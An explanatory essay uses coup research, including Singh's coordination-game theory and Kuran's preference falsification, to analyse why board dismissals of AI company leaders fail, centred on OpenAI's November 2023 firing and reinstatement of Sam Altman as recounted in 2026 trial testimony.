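# Why internal checks fail when leaders command loyalty: coup-proofing research and the removal of AI company leaders

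## Who can dismiss the head of an AI company, and what coup research studies

A company's board of directors normally has the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, but the dismissal does not always last. On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

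A body with the legal right to dismiss a leader can still fail to make the dismissal last. This matters for AI companies because several of them present their boards as a safeguard. If the person in charge takes unacceptable risks with a powerful system, the directors are supposed to be able to replace them. Political scientists have studied a related problem in states for decades, since a ruler's survival can depend on what soldiers, officers and ministers do in a few hours of confusion. Their research on coups is the main body of evidence on why some removals last and others fail.

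### The legal power to dismiss

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia are all Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the board manages the company or directs those who do, and the bylaws or the board determine how the company chooses its officers and how long they serve. The state's plain-language guide, *The Delaware Way*, counts hiring and firing executives among a board's ordinary business decisions. Unless the company's own rules require more, a majority of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum can decide. Acting without a meeting normally requires every director's written consent, so a chief executive who sits on the board can block the action by withholding it. Judges rarely interfere with a board's decisions, and they will not second-guess even an unwise one if most directors have no conflict of interest and act in good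 faith and with due care.

Stockholders elect the board at an annual meeting under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* provisions. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. If directors serve staggered terms, stockholders need a cause unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Investors who dislike a leader's dismissal cannot reverse it by their own vote, but they may be able to replace the directors who decided it.

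Founder voting control changes who wins such a vote. Each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and many founders have arranged for their shares to carry more. If the founders' shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, the founders have a majority of the votes once they own more than one-eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1 percent. SpaceX, the rocket company that also builds AI systems, is an extreme case. Elon Musk had 85 percent of the votes when it filed for its stock market listing, according to Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows* reports that, under the filing, only a vote of the ten-vote shares can remove Musk, and he owns most of those shares.

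When a nonprofit controls a company, the company's investors cannot vote out the people at the top, because the nonprofit has no owners. The OpenAI Foundation holds only 26 percent of OpenAI's equity, yet it can appoint and remove every director of the company. Delaware law allows such arrangements, since a charter may let one class of shares elect particular directors, and only holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. At Anthropic, an independent trust chooses a majority of the board. The OpenAI Foundation's formal power is strong, but many of its directors also sit on the company's board, as Stokel-Walker notes, so they would largely be disciplining themselves.

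OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a public purpose written into their charters. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated purpose. This widens what directors may consider but does not change who can dismiss whom.

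A Delaware court examined the duty in July 2026, in a case about MPower Financing, a lender to international students. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), the court ruled that directors of a public benefit corporation, unlike those of an ordinary company, need not seek the best available price when control changes hands. By the same reasoning, a board that dismissed a highly profitable chief executive for the sake of the public purpose might have some extra legal protection, though courts' usual deference to boards would probably protect it anyway. Directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries as such. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty, and together they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

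In return for rescue financing, two of MPower's existing lenders obtained the right to name a majority of its board and to veto the hiring and firing of managers. A company that runs short of money can bargain away the power to dismiss its leader, whatever the purpose in its charter.

### What a coup is, and why a dismissal is not one

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open effort by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to unseat the sitting chief executive. Burkina Faso had two in 2022, when Lieutenant Colonel Damiba deposed the president in January and other officers deposed Damiba eight months later.

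A lawful dismissal is not a coup, even when journalists call it a "boardroom coup". Powell and Thyne excluded 45 candidate events from their dataset because they were not illegal. In one of these, in Syria in 1962, a new premier had taken office through a vote of confidence in the assembly. They also exclude legal pressure, such as when a general told Thailand's prime minister to step down during mass protests in 2008, because the general was free to give that advice. By the same standard, neither the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 nor the employees who pressed for his return staged a coup.

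The comparison between companies and states concerns what makes a removal hold, not who is in the right. One practical reason to separate these questions is that it is much easier to find out whether a removal worked than why people attempted it. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, interviewed coup participants for around six hours each, then interviewed people who knew them, and still could not establish their motives. Some said convincingly that they had acted because an elected leader had become less democratic, but it then emerged that they had begun plotting years earlier, as Singh recalls in Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022).

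Both kinds of contest depend on an elite, the few people whose cooperation a leader needs. These are officers and ministers in a state, and directors, senior managers and large investors in a company. High office alone may not be enough to win. In Senegal in 1962, Prime Minister Mamadou Dia led a coup attempt that failed because he could not get enough support in the army.

Coup-proofing is what a ruler does to make others less likely to attempt a coup, or to succeed if they do. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) describes how Saddam Hussein used Baath Party files, which recorded every member's tribal ties, to put associates he trusted in key posts in Iraq and move those he doubted to marginal ones.

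Counterbalancing is a form of coup-proofing in which the ruler sets up armed forces that can resist a coup by the regular army. In a 2020 interview with Hamilton College, the political scientist Erica De Bruin stressed that these forces must report to the regime independently of the military chain of command. Otherwise a general who joined the plot could order them to stand aside. Saudi Arabia's National Guard is one such force. The regular army is based along the borders and invasion routes, and Quinlivan points out that the Guard's main garrisons lie between those bases and the capital.

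### Why people back the side they expect to win

Officers who learn that a coup is under way face a coordination problem, because the best choice for each depends on what they expect the others to do. Singh's book *Seizing Power* bases a theory of coups on this idea. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes the book's definition: "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing." Singh contrasts this with two older views, in which a coup is a battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election won by the more popular side.

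Expectations can overrule preferences in a coup. Suppose two officers must choose sides without knowing each other's choice. One prefers the president and the other prefers the plotters, but both want above all to avoid fighting each other. Singh's model is a game of this type, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, though the numbers below are only illustrative. Each officer scores 2 if they end up together on the side that officer prefers, 1 if they end up together on the other side, and 0 if they split. Suppose the president's supporter thinks the other officer will join the plotters with probability *q*. Staying with the president is then worth 2(1 − *q*) on average, and joining the plotters is worth *q*. Once *q* rises above two-thirds, the president's supporter does better by defecting, even though that officer still prefers the president.

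The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 fits this pattern. The plotters had the support of the top commanders and far more force than the defenders around Boris Yeltsin. Yeltsin's side spread the message that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting. Orbach (2017) writes in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that the plotters became almost certain their soldiers would disobey, called off the attack on the parliament, and were soon defeated.

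Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, observes that the theory's statistical support rests on only two patterns: senior officers' coups succeed more often, and past successes predict later ones. Either pattern could have another explanation. Generals, for example, also command more firepower. Orbach accepts the general model but thinks Singh dismisses belief too quickly. In the July 1944 plot against Hitler, both sides assumed that ordinary soldiers admired Hitler too much to follow rebel generals while he lived. When they learned that he had survived, even supporters of the plot began to desert. They were guessing what others would do, as the theory predicts, but they based their guess on what they thought those others believed.

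Loyalty is best defined broadly, as a willingness to side with the leader in a contest, whether because of belief, money, fear or an expectation that the leader will win. An employee who signs a letter supporting a dismissed chief executive may have any of these motives, and readers cannot tell which from the letter alone.

### Matching the roles

The table pairs the people in a coup with their nearest equivalents in a company.

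| In a state | In a company | Part in a removal |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler | Chief executive | The person whose removal is at issue |
| Officers | Senior managers | Pass the new orders down, or refuse |
| Soldiers | Staff | Do the work, or stop |
| Foreign patrons | Investors | Keep the money coming, or cut it off |

The last row may be the least obvious. After a coup, foreign governments and lenders such as the International Monetary Fund have often suspended support until an elected or civilian government returned, as Singh describes in the Democracy Paradox interview. Investors can put a similar condition on a company's next round of funding.

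The table has no row for the board because directors have legal authority to remove a leader and coup plotters do not. The closest equivalent in a state is a parliament that can vote a prime minister out. This authority is a real advantage for directors, and it is one reason for caution about comparing their position with a coup. Another is that staff can put pressure on a company by resigning, but not by using armed force as soldiers can.

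### Three tests of a check

A check on a leader, whether a board, a trust or a staff vote, works only if it can act lawfully, the people needed to carry out its decision do so, and the result lasts.

Some boards have no legal power to dismiss the company's leader. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk against his will, so their courage and judgment make little difference here. Most boards do have that power, but after the vote they still need other people to cooperate. Someone has to accept the job of successor, managers have to take instructions from that person, staff have to keep working, and funders have to keep funding the company.

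Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. By that rule, the Soviet plotters who kept Mikhail Gorbachev out for three days failed, and so would OpenAI's directors, who kept Altman out for four. But a week is a short test for a company, and it doesn't measure the damage to the organization. A dismissed leader might stay away for good while half the engineers leave too. A removal therefore holds if the leader stays out and the organization keeps working.

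The tests also affect one another. Directors who expect the staff to rebel may never call the vote, and outsiders can't distinguish their silence from satisfaction with the leader. Stokel-Walker distinguishes between having the legal right to intervene and actually doing so, and fear of the consequences is one plausible reason a board might not use that right.

People who have thought about failed removals disagree about why they fail and what would help. Some think loyalty outweighs legal authority, so a board cannot win once staff, managers and investors have sided with the leader. Others think boards lose because they prepare poorly, and could often succeed with their existing powers if they first chose a successor, prepared an explanation and found some allies. A third group argues that a leader with staff support should usually stay, because the people who work with that leader every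 day are well placed to judge. A fourth group favors better rules, such as trusts, special shares, staff votes or outside enforcement, that could make a removal hold even against a popular leader.

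## How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday. Outsiders could only guess at much of what happened in between until most of the main participants testified under oath in 2025 and 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, had sued the company in 2024. The witnesses in his lawsuit filled in many details, though they contradicted one another on several points.

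### How four directors came to have a majority

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and the nonprofit's board could hire and fire the chief executive. The board had nine members at the start of the year, and three left over the following months: the venture investor Reid Hoffman, the former congressman Will Hurd, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink.

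Six directors remained, and three of them worked at OpenAI: Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research center on security and technology.

The departures cut the board from nine members to six, which lowered a majority from five votes to four. The three outsiders and Sutskever could then outvote Altman and Brockman, but only if all four agreed. Sutskever said in a deposition in October 2025 that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". But the three who left were not necessarily Altman's allies. One of them, Zilis, testified that "there had been a couple of instances" in which she raised concerns about Altman internally,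 according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

### The evidence the directors had

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year and discussed it "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In his deposition, he would not call this planning, because removal had not seemed feasible while the board was larger.

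The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. It began with the charge that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set executives against one another. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. He also wrote a second memo, which criticized Brockman.

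Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo about Altman came from Murati. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked her accounts with several of the other executives they concerned, and said it had not occurred to him to do so. When he wrote the memo, he thought the board should dismiss Altman. In his deposition, he said he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. Because the memo drew on Murati's material, its agreement with her testimony about an incident is weaker confirmation than two independent accounts would be.

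The directors also had their own grievances. Toner and McCauley testified that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media. McCauley found this "extremely concerning", while Toner said she was used to the board not being well informed, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from the case. Altman called the launch a "research preview" of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about that particular release.

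Toner attributed the dismissal to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to any single event (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Soon after the crisis, she had denied that the directors wanted to slow down OpenAI's work (Robison, 2023).

### Friday, November 17

On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). They told Murati that night, leaving her less than a day to prepare.

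Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board. According to GeekWire, Murati called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. Thezvi's *OpenAI*, an earlier compilation of facts that a blogger published during the crisis, reports only one minute of warning. On either account, the directors did not consult Microsoft, their largest investor.

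At noon Pacific time, on a video call that did not include Brockman, the directors told Altman he was fired. They then announced, without giving an example, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman from the board, although he was free to stay on as president.

Brockman resigned within hours. *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes him as writing that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened by what the board did". Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers also quit that day. Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign.

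When asked whether the dismissal was a coup, Sutskever said he understood the choice of word but disagreed, because the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. He later testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

### The weekend

By Saturday morning Altman was talking with the board again. When Nadella texted at 7:42 a.m. to ask whether he was free, Altman replied that he was on a board call. That evening Nadella passed on a message from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Smith wrote that Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them when the state office opened on Monday. He offered to fund it and to "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

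Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated it would cost about $25 billion to take on OpenAI's team, including the pay and unvested shares it would have to match. That averages about $32 million for each of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees.

Sutskever testified that over the weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. He did not know which side had suggested the merger, and he opposed it. The other directors were more supportive, he recalled, Toner most of all. He said the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, but he did not know what they were.

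OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied that it would be consistent. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think these were such circumstances.

The directors also faced pressure from outside. By thezvi's account, venture investors, founders and other technology figures condemned them online almost unanimously, and the directors had two deadlines to resign, on Saturday and Sunday afternoon. The press reported that they had agreed in principle to resign. The talks then stalled over who would replace them and whether they would have to clear Altman of wrongdoing.

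On Sunday Murati and other executives invited Altman to the office. Murati was trying to rehire him and Brockman while the directors searched for someone else to run the company. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. They said in a statement that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

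Before accepting the job, Shear asked about the board's reasons for removing Altman. He wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and that he would not have taken the job without its support for selling OpenAI's models.

Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. When Altman asked how things were going, Murati answered, "Directionally very bad." She said the directors were convinced he had to leave. Altman asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", and offered to walk away if that would help. According to Altman's messages, D'Angelo had been seeking an arrangement the board could accept, but Altman and Nadella had rejected it and wanted to prepare a "plan b".

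Just before midnight Pacific time, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. In the same post, he said Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and looked forward to working with Shear. He later testified that hiring the two men was "definitely not my preferred thing", but he thought it would be worse if OpenAI's staff went to a competitor.

### The employee letter

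On Monday, November 20, OpenAI employees published a letter to the directors. thezvi reported that day that 505 of about 770 employees had signed it. Within days, more than 700 had signed, over 90% of employees, and Field puts the final count above 750.

The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. Microsoft had assured them that the subsidiary had jobs for every OpenAI employee. They said they would leave "imminently" unless all the current directors resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and it reinstated Altman and Brockman. They suggested appointing Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Will Hurd, who had left the board earlier that year.

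The signatories objected mainly to the way the directors had acted. They said the dismissal had put OpenAI's work and mission at risk, and that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations despite many requests. They did not say the allegations were false.

Employees had money at stake as well as their jobs. OpenAI had been preparing a tender offer, which would let employees sell shares to investors at a company valuation of $86 billion. Investors wanted more shares than were on offer, and the sale was due to close a few weeks later.

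Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever was the twelfth, joining a demand that every director, including himself, resign. He had written publicly that morning, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." Two and a half years later, he told the court that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He also said in his deposition that he had not worried about losing his own shares. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI systems with Sutskever, also called on the board to resign.

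Some executives doubted that the letter would work. When Altman asked Murati whether to send it to the board, she replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors did not care if everyone quit. By early Monday she was more hopeful, and told Scott that the board was close to resigning and that Sutskever had signed "our petition".

### The agreement of November 21

Shear spent part of Tuesday negotiating with the remaining directors, while Altman consulted Microsoft about who should replace them. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to William Gordon, a former Amazon director. He testified that both had ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. Scott called Greene a "strong strong no", GeekWire reported after the court released the names in 2026.

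Nadella told the court that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. A lawyer for Musk asked why none of Nadella's candidates had a background in safety. Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem and had wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing.

Altman eventually proposed a three-person board of Taylor, D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat, and Taylor would handle an investigation into the dismissal. Smith warned that Altman's future would then depend on Summers, whom he called "so mercurial". Altman disliked the terms but was willing to accept them. OpenAI announced his return that night.

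Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and Altman and Brockman returned. The signatories had obtained most of what they demanded, but D'Angelo, who had also voted to dismiss Altman, stayed on the board and was still a director in May 2026. Summers took the place they had suggested for Hurd. Altman had accepted an investigation and lost his seat on the board.

### Where the witnesses disagree

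Murati gave the most specific testimony about safety. In a recorded deposition that jurors saw on May 6, 2026, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed new models before release. Asked whether, as she understood it, he had been telling the truth, she answered "No". *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony.

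Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". She then made sure the model went through the review. This suggests that one executive could correct the problem, whatever its cause, without the board's help.

Sutskever's memo appears to cover the same episode, but he had relied on Murati and had not spoken to Kwon. He said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed one. His memo therefore adds little independent support for her account.

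Altman rejected the portrayal of him as dishonest. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that he told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board", attributed part of the conflict to "misunderstandings", and criticized how the directors had handled his removal. He also said he was not aware of some of the accusations. When Musk's lawyer put it to him that people he had done business with had called him a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

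News reports differ on whom Murati accused of "creating chaos" among executives, one of the most damaging phrases. Khaleej Times reports that she meant Altman, while Bloomberg reports that she meant Musk. Altman is more likely, because Murati had complained in a 2022 document, which she apparently gave to him, that constant panic at the company was generating "chaos and churn", and Musk had left OpenAI in 2018.

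The testimony conflicts most sharply over Murati's role. Toner testified that Murati's concerns had been a significant factor in the decision, but after the dismissal she seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team about this. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see who would win and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She called her criticisms of him "completely management related".

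These accounts are partly compatible, since an executive can complain about her boss without wanting him dismissed. Murati's 2022 document fits that reading, because she used it to ask for changes in how Altman managed. But that reading is harder to reconcile with Sutskever's testimony that he and Murati had long discussed removing Altman.

Accounts also conflict over how much the directors explained. Nadella testified that he never received a specific reason beyond the public statement. The employees complained that they had seen no written evidence. Yet Murati had texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". Most likely, the directors told Murati their reasons in conversation but would not put them in writing for the staff.

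Murati feared that the dismissal could destroy OpenAI. She testified that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she was worried about it "completely blowing up". Friday's resignations and the employee letter make her fear understandable. But because Altman returned, nobody found out how many signatories would have left. Murati had also added to the danger herself by being the first to sign the letter.

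Several witnesses had interests that could have biased their testimony. By 2026 Sutskever and Murati each ran their own AI company. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. Musk owned a competitor, and his lawyers had chosen many of the documents that became public. Messages from November 2023 are generally better evidence than later recollections, although people were writing them to persuade one another.

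### The law firm's review and the end of the lawsuit

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation that Altman had accepted. They chose the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, but not the full report.

WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board had led to the dismissal, according to Fortune (2024). In OpenAI's summary of the findings, the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The law firm also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever agreed in his deposition that the process was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience.

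These findings support the directors' legal right to dismiss Altman but are critical of how they used it. They do not settle whether Altman had been honest with the directors, because conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one. Altman had proposed the two directors who oversaw the review, which is a reason for some caution about its independence. But Microsoft's president had worried that Summers would be hard to predict, and Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt either man's independence.

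Taylor and Summers expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman. Altman rejoined the board the same month, less than four months after giving up his seat. Sutskever and Murati left OpenAI later in 2024.

Musk's lawsuit was partly another attempt to remove Altman. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose and asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their leadership roles and undo the company's conversion to a for-profit structure. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims on May 18, 2026, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

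The jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint (Fortune, 2026) or decide who had told the truth about Altman's dismissal. Musk vowed to appeal.

The table sets out what each group could formally do in November 2023, what it wanted, and what it did.

| Group | Formal power | What it wanted | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner | Four of six board votes, enough to dismiss the chief executive | A chief executive they could trust and supervise; Sutskever later wanted Altman back | Dismissed Altman, appointed Murati and then Shear, and finally accepted Altman's return |
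| Altman and Brockman | Two board votes, too few to block the decision | To return under a different board | Negotiated with the directors while preparing to join Microsoft |
| Murati and other senior managers | Authority over staff, but none over the board | A fuller explanation, then Altman's return | Invited Altman back to the office and signed the letter first |
| Other employees | None over the board | Altman and Brockman back, and new directors | More than 700 signed the letter threatening to leave |
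| Microsoft | No board seat, but a veto over some major decisions, such as mergers | To keep OpenAI's staff away from competitors | Offered jobs to all staff and commented on possible directors |
| Other investors | No vote on the nonprofit's board | Altman's return and protection for the company's value | Condemned the directors in public |

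## The view that loyalty outweighs legal authority

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, yet they gave way within four days. This is unsurprising on the view that the outcome of a removal depends on how the people around a leader expect one another to behave. On that view, a legal right to dismiss matters only to the extent that it changes those expectations.

### Singh's evidence

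Naunihal Singh makes the fullest case for this view in *Seizing Power*, which treats coups as coordination games. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016), Singh says he spent 300 hours talking with people who had taken part in ten coup attempts in Ghana. Orbach reports that most of the officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose. They joined the likely winner out of self-interest and a sense of responsibility to their soldiers. Some backed a side they had hoped would lose, because they thought a long fight would be worse for the country than a win by either side. Singh told Democracy Paradox that the Spanish Civil War, which grew out of a coup that neither side could finish, still haunts military officers.

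These accounts need some caution, because officers' reasons for joining a side are as hard to verify as plotters' motives. An officer who sincerely supported a regime that was later disgraced has a good reason to say that politics played no part in his choice.

Singh counted 471 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. He sorted the attempts by the rank of their leaders. Generals usually led those from the top, while majors and colonels, who command the fighting units, led those from the middle. Junior officers and enlisted men led those from the bottom. Attempts led by higher ranks were more likely to succeed.

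Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found a similar gap in newer data on 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Officers who already belonged to the political elite, such as defense ministers, chiefs of staff and members of a ruling junta, succeeded in 76.4 percent of their attempts, compared with 29 percent for all other officers. The study classifies officers by political position rather than by rank alone. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel when he led Egypt's 1952 coup, which counts as an outsider's attempt. He was still a colonel in 1954, but his move against General Naguib that year counts as an insider's because he then sat on the junta.

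Sutton objected that senior officers may win simply because they command more firepower. But colonels directly command the fighting units, so a general has that firepower only if the colonels obey. A general also has the standing to call the other commanders together. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson describes a tactic from Singh's book. The plotters assemble the top officers, announce that a coup is under way and that everyone present has agreed to it, and then wait. If nobody objects, each officer takes the others' silence for consent.

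Insiders' high success rate may partly reflect better timing, and this explanation is harder to rule out. A defense minister can see when a ruler is weak, and may act only when almost any plot would work.

One of Singh's own cases also fits the book's argument poorly. In Ghana in 1967, plotters took control of the messages going out, and senior officers held back from opposing them. Mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters anyway. Beth Rabinowitz, reviewing the book in The Strategy Bridge, concludes that loyalty mattered more than messaging in this case and finds it odd that Singh offers it as support.

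### Why the announcement matters

Coup plotters try to seize broadcasting stations early because a broadcast reaches everyone at once, and everyone knows that it does. This creates what game theorists call common knowledge, in which each person knows something and also knows that the others know it. If a plotter sent fifty colonels the same message privately, each colonel would still wonder what the other forty-nine had heard.

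Singh thinks the content of a broadcast matters as much as the channel. In Singh's view, plotters should announce that they have already won rather than explain why they are right, because officers who believe the claim will fall into line and so make it true. Singh explained in On the Media's *Breaking news consumers handbook military coup edition* that it helps if a general appears in person, because people assume that no general would do so without expecting to succeed. Turkey's plotters in 2016 instead had a newsreader read an anonymous statement. They also failed to shut down a channel in time to stop President Erdoğan from using it.

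A case in the same interview complicates any simple contrast between loyalty and law. In 1981, King Juan Carlos of Spain defeated a coup by condemning it on television in his military uniform. Japan had a comparable episode in February 1936, when junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo. Orbach writes that some undecided officers had begun to think the rebels would win, until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. Orbach takes this as evidence that ideology matters in coups, and it surely did, but each officer could also tell from the emperor's order what every other officer would do.

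A recognized right can therefore settle a contest if people expect others to honor it. Most dismissals of chief executives probably work this way. Managers follow the successor's instructions without counting supporters, because they assume everyone else will do the same. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, argues that game theory has to start from the social setting, because a country where bloodless coups are routine differs greatly from one where a coup breaks with all precedent. By the same reasoning, a board's order should carry less weight in a company whose staff have never known another leader.

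### A manager's choice

An invented example shows how much expectations can matter. A manager privately wants the board to remove the leader. What she gains or loses depends on which side she backs and which side wins.

| | Board wins | Leader wins |
|---|---|---|
| She backs the board | 6 | −10 |
| She backs the leader | −10 | 5 |

She slightly prefers removal. Winning with the board is worth 6 to her, winning with the leader is worth 5, and she loses 10 if she backs the losing side.

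Let *p* be the chance that the board wins. The two choices are then worth, on average:

- Backing the board: 6*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 16*p* − 10
- Backing the leader: 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 5 − 15*p*

She does better with the board when 16*p* − 10 is greater than 5 − 15*p*, which is true when *p* is above 15/31, or about 0.48. She will side with the board in an even contest, but not if the board is clearly behind.

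Now suppose the leader punishes people who backed the board, while the board barely punishes those who backed the leader. She loses 20 if she backs the board and the leader wins, but only 2 if she backs the leader and the board wins. This difference is plausible because a leader who survives stays in charge of promotions and knows who was disloyal, whereas a board that has just won needs the staff to stay. Backing the board now has an expected payoff of 6*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 26*p* − 20, and backing the leader has an expected payoff of 5(1 − *p*) − 2*p*, or 5 − 7*p*. She backs the board only if 33*p* exceeds 25, so the threshold is about 0.76.

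Her opinion of the leader hasn't changed. But if she gives the board a 70 percent chance of winning, she now sides with the leader, because that choice is worth 0.1 on average and backing the board is worth −1.8. Stronger convictions would lower her threshold, but to bring it down to one-half, she would have to value a win with the board at 23 instead of 6.

### How a whole staff can back a leader it wants gone

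Suppose a hundred managers have these payoffs, and whichever side more of them join wins. Each initially gives the board a 70 percent chance of winning. If neither side punishes more than the other, that is well above the 48 percent threshold for backing the board, so all hundred back it. If only the leader punishes, the threshold is 76 percent, so all hundred back the leader, even though they all wanted the leader removed and initially thought the board was more likely to win.

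A manager who expects the other ninety-nine to back the leader will do the same, because standing alone with the board would get her −20. When every manager expects this, they all back the leader and each gets 5. Each would get 6 if they all switched to the board together, but proposing this means revealing disloyalty to people who may report it.

Davidson makes the same point about armies. If two-thirds of the soldiers know that they all support the president, a plotter with the remaining third will lose. But if they don't know this about one another, a tenth of the army may be enough to take power. That tenth can seize the main buildings, frighten the key commanders into silence and claim general support, while the loyal soldiers have no safe way to find out that they are the majority.

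In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran calls the underlying behavior preference falsification, which means publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of what others may do. It makes the manager's problem worse, because she has to estimate *p* from what her colleagues say and do in public. If they praise the leader out of caution, she will overestimate the leader's real support, and her own cautious praise will mislead them in the same way.

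Kuran also explained how such support can disappear suddenly. People differ in how much open opposition they need to see before they join it. In a group of ten managers, the first might be willing to speak out against the leader regardless of what the others do. The second and third will each speak out once two people have, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the ninth, who needs eight. The tenth never will. Only the first manager speaks, so the leader looks secure. If the second manager then becomes slightly bolder and needs only one person to have spoken, the second joins the first, the third joins them, and the rest follow in turn until nine of the ten openly oppose the leader.

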